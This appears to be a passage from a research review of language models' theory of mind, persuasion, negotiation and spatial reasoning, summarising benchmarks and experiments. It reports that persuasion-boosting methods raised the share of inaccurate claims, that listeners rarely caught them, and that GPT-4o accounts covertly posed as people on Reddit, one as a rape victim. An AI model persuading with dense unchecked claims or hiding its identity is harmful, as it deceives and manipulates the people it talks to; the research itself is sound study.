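Tests of false belief cover only part of theory of mind. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 types of task, most of them adapted from psychology. Its 8,513 entries, in Chinese and English, include tasks such as spotting a lie and recognizing a hidden emotion. Models had to pick one of four answers without writing out any reasoning, which may have lowered some scores. Meta's Llama 2 models, from 2023, got 45 to 55 per cent right, and the best models of late 2025 got more than 80 per cent.

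Most models did well on tasks about emotions, wishes and figurative language, but very badly on tasks about what someone else can perceive. The median score on the perception tasks was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The study had no separate human test-takers, but the experts who labelled the perception items agreed on every answer. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on a task about hidden emotions but 62 per cent on one about whether seeing something leads to knowing it, which children master before they understand hidden emotions.

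GPT-4o was also strong on intentions and weak on viewpoints in the CoreCognition results, but that test used pictures. Tong and colleagues used only text, so poor vision cannot explain their result. However, they created the items for one spatial viewpoint task by swapping the nouns in five templates, so a model that misunderstood one layout would have repeated its mistake many times.

High scores on wishes may be misleading as well. Models averaged about 95 per cent on a task about people with several desires, but about 60 per cent on a task about whether someone else's tastes differ from one's own, which psychologists first used with toddlers. Wishes also seem harder than beliefs to infer from behaviour. MMToM-QA is a benchmark about the beliefs and goals of a character at home. In the text version, o1-preview answered 96 per cent of the belief questions correctly but only 51 per cent of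 the goal questions, according to the figures in de Haan and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 74.5 per cent on beliefs and 39.8 per cent on goals.

### Playing against another mind

In all these tests, the model is a spectator. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) has models play a board game. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a hint for each one. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and Eve both try to guess the code, but Eve doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then sees the right answer, so Eve gradually learns what sort of hint goes with each digit.

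Alice therefore has to choose hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve. She and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice. They win if neither happens in eight turns.

Human pairs won four of their ten games against Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. The researchers then replayed these games with the same human hints but a model in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning did worse than the humans, winning 17 per cent of the time, but much better than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-70B, two non-reasoning models that each won 3 per cent.

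The models ranked differently when Lupu and colleagues adapted two experiments from child psychology. In the first experiment, a child finds pencils in a Smarties box and must then say what they had thought was inside and what another child would think. In the game, the researchers revealed the keywords to a model playing Eve, then asked what it had believed before and what a second interceptor would believe. The lenient version counted any answer other than the true keywords as correct. Most models did well on it, with Llama 3.1-70B slightly ahead of o1 and Claude 3.7.

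No model scored above 10 per cent on the strict version, which required the answer to match the model's own earlier guess. This requirement is severe because the researchers gave each prompt independently, so the model had no record of that guess.

The second experiment had Alice predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted that Eve would crack the code on nearly every turn, but she did so only about 52 per cent of the time. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Emphasizing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. A model that really expected Eve to succeed should also have chosen different hints.

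Llama recognized that Eve could only guess on the first turn, but it predicted her guesses less accurately overall than the other models did. Its lead over the reasoning models was slight in one experiment and partial in the other, a weaker result than the paper's claim that newer models are "significantly worse" suggests. The 2026 summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' failings to those of children under five. That comparison fits the second experiment better than the first, because most models passed the lenient version of the first.

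### Why the results for reasoning models conflict

Reasoning helped with altered stories but not with the experiments in Decrypto. This may be partly because de Haan and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5. The tasks also differ. The answer to a story usually follows from facts on the page, so a model that reasons for longer has more chances to check who saw what. In Decrypto, the model knows the keywords, and to predict Eve's guess it has to work out how the hints look to someone who doesn't. Longer reasoning may not help if it starts from the keywords, because every hint then looks obvious.

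There is no sign that training on stories helped in the game either. ExploreToM, a program by Sclar and colleagues, generates stories designed to be difficult for models. Lupu and colleagues tested a small Llama model that Sclar's team had trained on such stories. As Eve, it intercepted an average of 4.0 codes over the ten human games, compared with 6.3 for the same model without the training. The margin of error was wide, so the training may not have done harm. Even on ExploreToM's own stories, step-by-step prompting had mixed effects in *CogRSI*, raising one of the two scores from 72.5 to 79.5 and lowering the other from 50.0 to 44.4.

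Interaction cannot be the whole explanation, because models also failed on SimpleToM, which consists of static stories. In both SimpleToM and Decrypto, the model knows something important that the other person does not, and nothing in the question draws attention to this difference, but in the classic task a character's absence is a familiar sign of it. Giving the same models the same problem as a story and as a game would show how much each factor matters, but none of these studies did so.

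### A model of minds or patterns in stories?

Researchers also disagree about what passing a test would prove. When early GPT models began to pass false-belief tasks, Michal Kosinski suggested theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. The results on Ullman's altered stories suggested the models had instead learned the pattern of the task.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that comparing models' test scores with people's cannot settle whether models have a theory of mind. They define a theory of mind as a causal model of how beliefs and wishes produce behaviour. They say it need not resemble the human one, but it should combine costs, beliefs and wishes systematically, work in unfamiliar settings, and explain behaviour in ways that agree with its predictions.

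In the first setting of a November 2024 test, GPT-4o had to predict which of two containers a man named Jason would open. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. He believes that each contains apples, oranges or both, and he likes one fruit or both. If he likes only apples, he should walk to the basket only when he thinks that the box has only oranges and the basket has some apples. The reverse holds if he likes only oranges. He should therefore walk in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and wishes, so always answering "box" would be right 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did better than that, and its answers agreed most closely with a model that took into account the effort of walking, his beliefs and his wishes.

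The second setting replaces the fruit with films. One starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. The two settings are supposed to have the same structure, so a single causal model should give matching predictions. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it inferred mental states from what someone did, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for wishes. Even within one setting, the mental states it inferred from an action did not reliably lead it to predict that action.

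But the two settings are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. The later film would then be the right answer in 6 of the 27 combinations instead of 4, and even a perfectly consistent predictor would have a correlation of about 0.78. GPT-4o's correlation is still well below that. More importantly, the study covers only one old model and gives no human scores, so it doesn't show how consistent people would be.

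Street and colleagues take a more permissive view: a model could have theory of mind even if it works differently from people, as long as the process is general and robust. They also note that adults don't apply theory of mind reliably in every social situation. De Haan and colleagues think many failures show unreliable use of a skill, not its absence.

The reminders in SimpleToM support this up to a point. A model with no grasp of how beliefs lead to actions could hardly improve from 67 to 97 per cent just because the prompt repeated its own answer. But a model with a unified theory of mind should not have needed the reminder, and o1-preview's trouble with true beliefs looks like a learned pattern. These results suggest that models have a good deal of usable knowledge about minds, but that the wording of a question strongly affects whether they apply it. Explicit belief modelling, the approach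 of the benchmark *OmniToM* (2026), could make this easier to study, because when a model sets out who believes what, researchers can check whether its predictions follow from those beliefs.

### Which failures matter for predicting real people?

The most serious failure is to assume that other people have the same information as the model. An AI assistant that has read someone's messages, the news and a shop's reviews will often have information that its user doesn't. Gu and colleagues describe an athlete who regularly eats at a restaurant whose burgers contain an illegal growth hormone. If an assistant has read about the contamination and assumes that the athlete has too, it will predict that he'll refuse the burger and so may not warn him. Reminding the assistant to consider what he knows might prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem and include the reminder.

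Misreading what people want would matter in a negotiation, where people often hide their priorities and the other side has to infer them from offers and refusals. It is less clear whether persuasion needs the same skill. Wrongly attributing false beliefs to people would also be a problem, because a model would expect them to be confused when they understand the situation.

Sixth-order reasoning is less important. Few everyday decisions depend on it, and a model that did it perfectly could still predict people badly, because the majority answer among Street's participants was wrong for 18 per cent of the sixth-order statements. People also rarely need to reconstruct another person's exact guesses at four secret words. The mistake about the flower on the suitcase would do little harm in most text conversations, but a household robot that made it might tell Adu where to find a flower he is already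 looking at.

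## How well do models persuade and negotiate?

Models have done better at persuasion than their uneven record at inferring people's beliefs and wishes would suggest. There is less evidence on negotiation, and it is harder to interpret.

### Measuring a change of mind

The most detailed evidence on what makes a model persuasive comes from three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model by text. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. Conversations could run to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average.

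The control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion. Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40, and afterwards the average is 52 for people who talked to the model and 41 for the control group. The persuasive effect is then 52 − 41 = 11 percentage points. Without the control group, the researchers would have estimated it as 52 − 40 = 12 points.

A fixed message shifted attitudes about two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted them by 6.1 points, and a conversation shifted them by 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6.

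The researchers contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained, so participants hadn't just been giving polite answers on the day.

### How much computing power is better post-training worth?

Larger models were generally more persuasive. Across 17 models, their persuasive effect rose by an average of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. But in a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although outside estimates put them at the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training.

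If *n* tenfold increases in computing power would produce the same gain, then

1.59*n* = 3.50,

which gives *n* ≈ 2.2. Since each step multiplies the computing power by ten, the total is 10^2.2, or about 160 times as much.

The table applies the same calculation to the other methods that the researchers tried.

| Change | Gain (points) | Equivalent tenfold increases | Computing power multiplied by |
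|---|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 2.2 | 160 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (Llama models) | 2.32 | 1.5 | 29 |
| Prompting the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.4 | 28 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. With this method, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

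The figure of 160 is only a rough guide. The 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 2.13 points, which gives a range of about 44 to 1,900 times. The calculation also compares one unusually large difference between two versions with an average over many models. Among commercial models alone, larger models were not reliably more persuasive, perhaps because their developers had post-trained them in such different ways. GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much computing power as GPT-4o, yet it was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. The ranking of the methods is more certain than the figure of 160, and it suggests that a developer who wanted a more persuasive model would do better to change its post-training than to build a bigger one.

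### Many claims, some of them false

The best of the eight strategies was to supply facts and evidence. Models given this instruction had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which depend more on understanding the listener, did worse than that basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen without judging.

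The successful methods all led models to make more checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant.

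Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, according to a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Asking the newer GPT-4o to provide information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The post-training that made it more persuasive than its predecessor also lowered its accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, a model over two years older.

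False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. Models that imitated successful conversations became nearly 5 points more accurate and no less persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of relevant facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. If so, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy comes from how developers and users push for persuasion, and better fact-checking inside the system could reduce it.

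The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best model, prompt and training would shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

### From parity with people to a clear lead

Until recently, studies that compared models with human persuaders found no consistent winner. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the results of seven earlier studies and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The individual results varied widely. The model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together explained about 82 per cent of the variation between studies, although seven studies are very few for an analysis with that many factors.

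How persuasive a model appears can depend heavily on the experiment's set-up. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would end up closer to its side by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who lacked it. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64 per cent of comparisons (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the information, its lead over people was not statistically significant.

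The format required participants to argue for a position themselves, which tended to harden their views. GPT-4 was also instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which would have ruled out the dense argument that worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a persuader in a chat window argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for being right, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a human. People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right, compared with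 82 per cent when Claude argued for the right answers and 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong ones.

Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question of the quiz to roughly 4 on the last. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time after they had stayed confident of the right answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. Human persuaders showed no such drop. DeepSeek v3 showed a similar decline, and its overall lead over human persuaders was not significant.

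### Debaters, canvassers and the models of 2026

The toughest comparison so far is a set of four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. To find strong human persuaders, the researchers picked about the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary people in a persuasion tournament and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted attitudes compared with a neutral conversation, and how many points further the models shifted them.

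| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of the persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

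Debaters had taken a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI had produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

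Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied. People did learn to distrust Claude in the quiz, but there they sometimes knew the right answer themselves. Someone who hears 37 claims about housing policy can seldom check many of them. Accuracy varied a good deal between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

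The two teams disagree about why models win. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude benefited from sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. The number of claims is the better-supported explanation for political arguments. A two-option quiz question leaves less room for many facts, so a confident tone may have mattered more there.

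The AI was also better at raising money. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve, because earlier research had found that the fact-heavy style that changes people's opinions is less effective at getting them to act.

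Most of these persuasive effects wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

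### What "superhuman persuasion" would have to mean

In typed conversations with strangers, models have changed more minds than any group of experts researchers have tested them against. But the conditions favoured the AI, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers normally work face to face or by phone. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people the listener already knows and trusts.

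Critics could object that an AI which ties with people at human speed just writes faster than they do and isn't more persuasive. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Speed counts when predicting the effects of a campaign's chatbot, because nobody would slow it down to be fair. The tie is more informative for judging how well a model understands people, because it gives no sign that the AI had found arguments or insights into its listeners that a good debater with more time couldn't have found.

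Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research group Forethought, proposes a much broader standard that covers mass persuasion, holding attention, building relationships and deception as well as argument. Linch describes four levels: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, the best people in the world, and a level meaningfully beyond them in several respects. Linch places current AI between the first two because its visible influence in the world is far smaller than one would expect from the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also accepts the laboratory results but argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the laboratory, since an AI cannot make people listen.

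Low visible impact is weak evidence about ability, though, because impact also depends on who has tried to use the models and whether anyone would notice. Linch's own article mentions an exception, in which researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of users, whereas human raters in an OpenAI test had put the same model's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The covert accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim, which no ethics board would allow in an ordinary experiment. Laboratory studies may therefore understate how persuasive models can be because they forbid deception, although they may also overstate it because the participants are a captive audience.

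A useful claim of superhuman persuasion should specify the medium, the human competitors, whether the outcome is an opinion or an action, and how long the effect must last. The evidence is strong for immediate changes in attitude after short typed conversations, but there is no comparable test against the best human persuaders for votes, large purchases or loyalties that last for years.

### Does a persuader need to understand the person?

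Giving models information about the person they were trying to persuade helped only slightly in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. The researchers tried three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with personal details such as age and party, and training a reward model on the same details. The average gain was 0.43 points on top of an effect of 8.5, and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. If persuasion depended on modelling a particular person, this information should have helped much more.

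Earlier results support this. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones, however many personal attributes it used. *Tailored Truths* (2025) reports that personalized debating alone was less persuasive than a fixed argument, while combining personalization with statistics was the most persuasive. The debates of Salvi and colleagues had seemed to be the main exception, but their *Author Correction* (2026) reports that a calculation error affected the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information. The corrected difference is not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07), though the estimate still favours personalization and its uncertainty range is wide.

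Understanding the listener may still help a model persuade. A model without a personal profile can learn about someone from what they write during the conversation, so these experiments measure only the value of knowing something in advance. Age and party are also crude guides to what someone thinks. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result did not rule out effective personalization and suggested that the result might be a lower bound.

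Moore and colleagues tested the role of theory of mind more directly, with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the effects of each proposal, while the target knows only some. The target will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but will pick another if it learns everything, so listing every fact fails. The persuader has to ask what the target knows and values, and then reveal only the facts that help.

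The researchers first used a simple program as the target. It always chose the proposal that best fitted its values, and it answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. They then used people who had been assigned values, and finally people with their own values. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders, in per cent.

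| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Program | Visible | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| Person with own values | Visible | 94 | 54 |

When o3 had to find out what the target program thought, it did no better than revealing facts at random. It revealed twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. Against people with assigned values, it asked even fewer questions, an average of 0.4 per game, yet it persuaded half of them. The same information would have persuaded the program in only 2 per cent of those games.

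People almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better, so o3 does not seem to have talked them into bad choices. Part of the explanation is that people cooperate. They mention what they care about without being asked, and they may accept the persuader's favourite when they lose nothing by doing so, whereas the program kept its original choice in a tie. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3's failure against the program might reflect trouble with planning several steps ahead, or with a partner that reveals so little.

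The last row is the best evidence that knowing the listener can matter. When o3 could see how people had answered a survey about their priorities, its success rate rose from 43 to 94 per cent. Those figures rest on only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer significant if the researchers include games they had excluded because the target's first choice did not fit their stated values. Still, information about the listener might help more here than in the political conversations, because success in the game depends on a few known priorities and different people need different facts. In an argument about housing policy, the same evidence may work on nearly everyone.

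Models can therefore become more persuasive without getting better at theory of mind. A reward model that has learned which replies usually shift opinions predicts people's reactions, which is a kind of social modelling, but it can do this without working out what any individual believes. More training of this sort, or more facts per minute, would make a model more persuasive but leave it just as likely to answer as if Mary could see the mould in her crisps. No study has yet given a series of models both a persuasion task and belief-tracking tests, which would show how closely the two abilities improve together.

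### What there is to win in a negotiation

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would accept before walking away. Suppose Ana wants to sell a wardrobe before she moves, and a dealer has offered £60 for it. She shouldn't take less than £60 from anyone else. A buyer who could get a similar wardrobe elsewhere for £100 shouldn't pay more than that. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the £40 between the two limits is the surplus to be divided. If they agree on £70, Ana gains £10 and the buyer £30, so Ana's share is

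(70 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 25 per cent.

If the buyer's limit were £50, there would be no surplus, and the right outcome would be no deal.

Reaching a deal and getting a good share of the gains are separate skills, and an agent can do better at one by doing worse at the other. Say Ana is choosing between two AI agents to sell her goods, and each sale creates a £40 gain to split with the buyer. One agent closes 95 per cent of sales and gets her an average of 40 per cent of the gain. The other is tougher, closing 60 per cent of sales and getting her 60 per cent of the gain. The first earns her an average of 0.95 × 0.40 × £40 = £15.20 per attempt, and the second £14.40. Comparing only the prices of completed sales would rank the second agent higher, even though it earns her less.

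Resisting exploitation is a separate skill. A buyer might falsely claim that a neighbour is selling the same wardrobe for £50, and an agent that believed this might sell Ana's for £55, less than the dealer would have paid. Or the agent might reveal that she would accept £60, leaving the buyer little reason to offer £80. An agent that does well on average could still make such mistakes occasionally, and opponents who discovered the weakness would trigger them more often.

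### From Diplomacy to negotiation tournaments

The best-known early success was Cicero, a system that Meta announced in 2022 for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for control of Europe, talking privately in pairs before everyone reveals their moves at the same time. Players need allies, but promises are not binding, so they have to judge whom to trust. Cicero predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, used those predictions to choose its own moves, and then wrote messages that fitted its plan. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

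Cicero had an explicit component for predicting other players, which an ordinary chatbot lacks. But a Diplomacy score depends on both tactics and deal-making, and a player who calculates moves very well can win with mediocre conversation. The result shows that a specialized system could negotiate well enough to support strong play in one game, but it is weaker evidence of how well Cicero modelled its partners.

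Later competitions mostly pitted language models against one another. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a tournament in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. As in research on human negotiators, warmth, dominance and planning all mattered to how well an agent did. This suggests that a good general approach can help a negotiator, but it doesn't show that a model understands people. A warm tone might work on another language model simply because both learned from human conversations.

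*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) shows why success in one-to-one bargaining may not carry over to a market. The study compared nine designs in a tournament, from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, and also ran the tournament with nine agents based on language models. One agent, trained by reinforcement learning only in isolated negotiations, found partners far less often when it had to compete with rivals for a limited number of customers. Training the same design against rivals solved that problem, but this version then failed because the values it received in use differed from those in training. According to the paper, an isolated contest between two negotiators would not have revealed this mismatch.

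*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies what could go wrong if people let AI spend their money. One agent plays the buyer and another the seller, and they haggle over a real consumer product in a simulated sale.

### Agents that traded their owners' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade things that people actually owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed 186 deals over the office messaging system without consulting anyone. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. They rated the fairness of the deals close to 4, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

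Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

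The people on the losing side did not notice that they had done worse. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred what Haiku had got them. The experiment gives evidence on all three skills, but of unequal quality. The agents could clearly reach deals. The stronger model got better prices, but its share of the surplus can't be calculated without knowing everyone's reservation price. There is only a hint of exploitation. Sales from an Opus agent to a Haiku agent averaged $24.18, against $18.63 between two Opus agents, but different goods may have changed hands. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, so nobody was trying to cheat, and Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive.

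### Does bargaining depend on knowing the other side?

Anthropic's examples suggest that an agent can negotiate well without a detailed model of the other person. Opus offered a laboratory-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus may have got the higher price because it had a better estimate of what rubies are worth and buyers were competing, without inferring anything about a particular buyer. A better model of the buyer should still help, because a seller who knew the buyer's limit could ask for just under it.

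Employees' instructions to their agents about how to negotiate had little effect. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold things for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, aggressive bargaining made no significant difference to selling prices, and it did not help buyers pay less.

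Understanding the other side should matter more when there is something to trade besides the price. If Ana would pay £20 to have the wardrobe gone by Friday, and collecting it then would cost the buyer only £5 in inconvenience, agreeing on Friday adds £15 to the surplus. To find that gain, an agent has to learn what each side cares about, including the person it represents. Models have been weak at inferring wishes from behaviour, and a ten-minute interview leaves a lot to infer. Claude judged one employee's taste correctly but bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned, without working out that he had no use for a second one.

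## How well do models reason about space and objects, and can they act on it?

In a written physics problem, someone has already turned the scene into numbers. Suppose a wardrobe stands on a 25-degree loading ramp, and the coefficient of friction between them is 0.4. The wardrobe slides if the tangent of the angle is larger than the coefficient, and since tan 25° is about 0.47, it does. Language models can do much harder calculations. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

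Someone standing beside the van has no such figures. They have to judge by eye how steep and slippery the ramp is and whether the wardrobe is top-heavy. Models have been much weaker at this.

At least one model can reason well about layouts and movement when it has exact information about where things are. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle worlds whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. It turned each world into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was where. That works well in an abstract puzzle, where the state of play is exact. A photograph of a hallway has no coordinates attached, so a model has to work out the layout before it can reason about it.

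### How a viewpoint question goes wrong

Suppose a model watches a video tour of Ana's flat, then sees a photo taken in the hall. The kettle is in the kitchen, out of shot. Which way would the photographer have to turn to face it?

The model first has to work out where the kettle is from the hall. Say it is due north, at a compass bearing of 0°. Next it has to work out which way the camera points, by matching something in the photograph to the video. Say the front door shows that the camera faces east, at 90°. The answer is then

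bearing of the kettle − heading of the camera = 0° − 90° = −90°,

which is a quarter turn to the left. But if the model thinks the camera faces west, at 270°, the same subtraction gives −270°, which is equivalent to a quarter turn to the right. The model has remembered the kitchen correctly and done the sum correctly, and its answer is exactly backwards.

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-5 making this kind of mistake when it had to relate views of a scene that barely overlapped. In its written reasoning, the model began sensibly by looking for things that appeared in more than one view, but it then misjudged how the camera had turned. The researchers suspect that models lack a basic representation of space, so even a sound strategy leads them to wrong answers.

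A model with an egocentric bias skips the middle step. *SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 vision-language models and found a strong egocentric bias. Its questions progress from single objects that move or turn to whole scenes viewed from somewhere else. People got 91.2 per cent right. The models understood rotation poorly and gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reworded a question or swapped its terms. Anyone with a consistent picture of a room would agree that if the lamp is left of the sofa, the sofa is right of the lamp.

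Larger models did better on SpinBench, and some abilities appeared only in the larger ones. CoreCognition found the opposite for viewpoint-taking, so it is unclear how much size helps. Models' accuracy on SpinBench was also strongly related to how long people took to answer, which suggests that some of the questions are hard for people too, not just for models that read images badly.

### Where GPT-5 was close to people, and where it was not

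Cai and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on eight benchmarks. The table gives GPT-5's results on all of them except CoreCognition, which covers much besides space and on which GPT-5 nearly matched people. The last column shows what percentage of the gap between guessing and the human score GPT-5 had closed.

| Benchmark | Main subject | Guessing | GPT-5 | People | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
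| SITE | Positions and relations in images and video | 0.0 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 92 |
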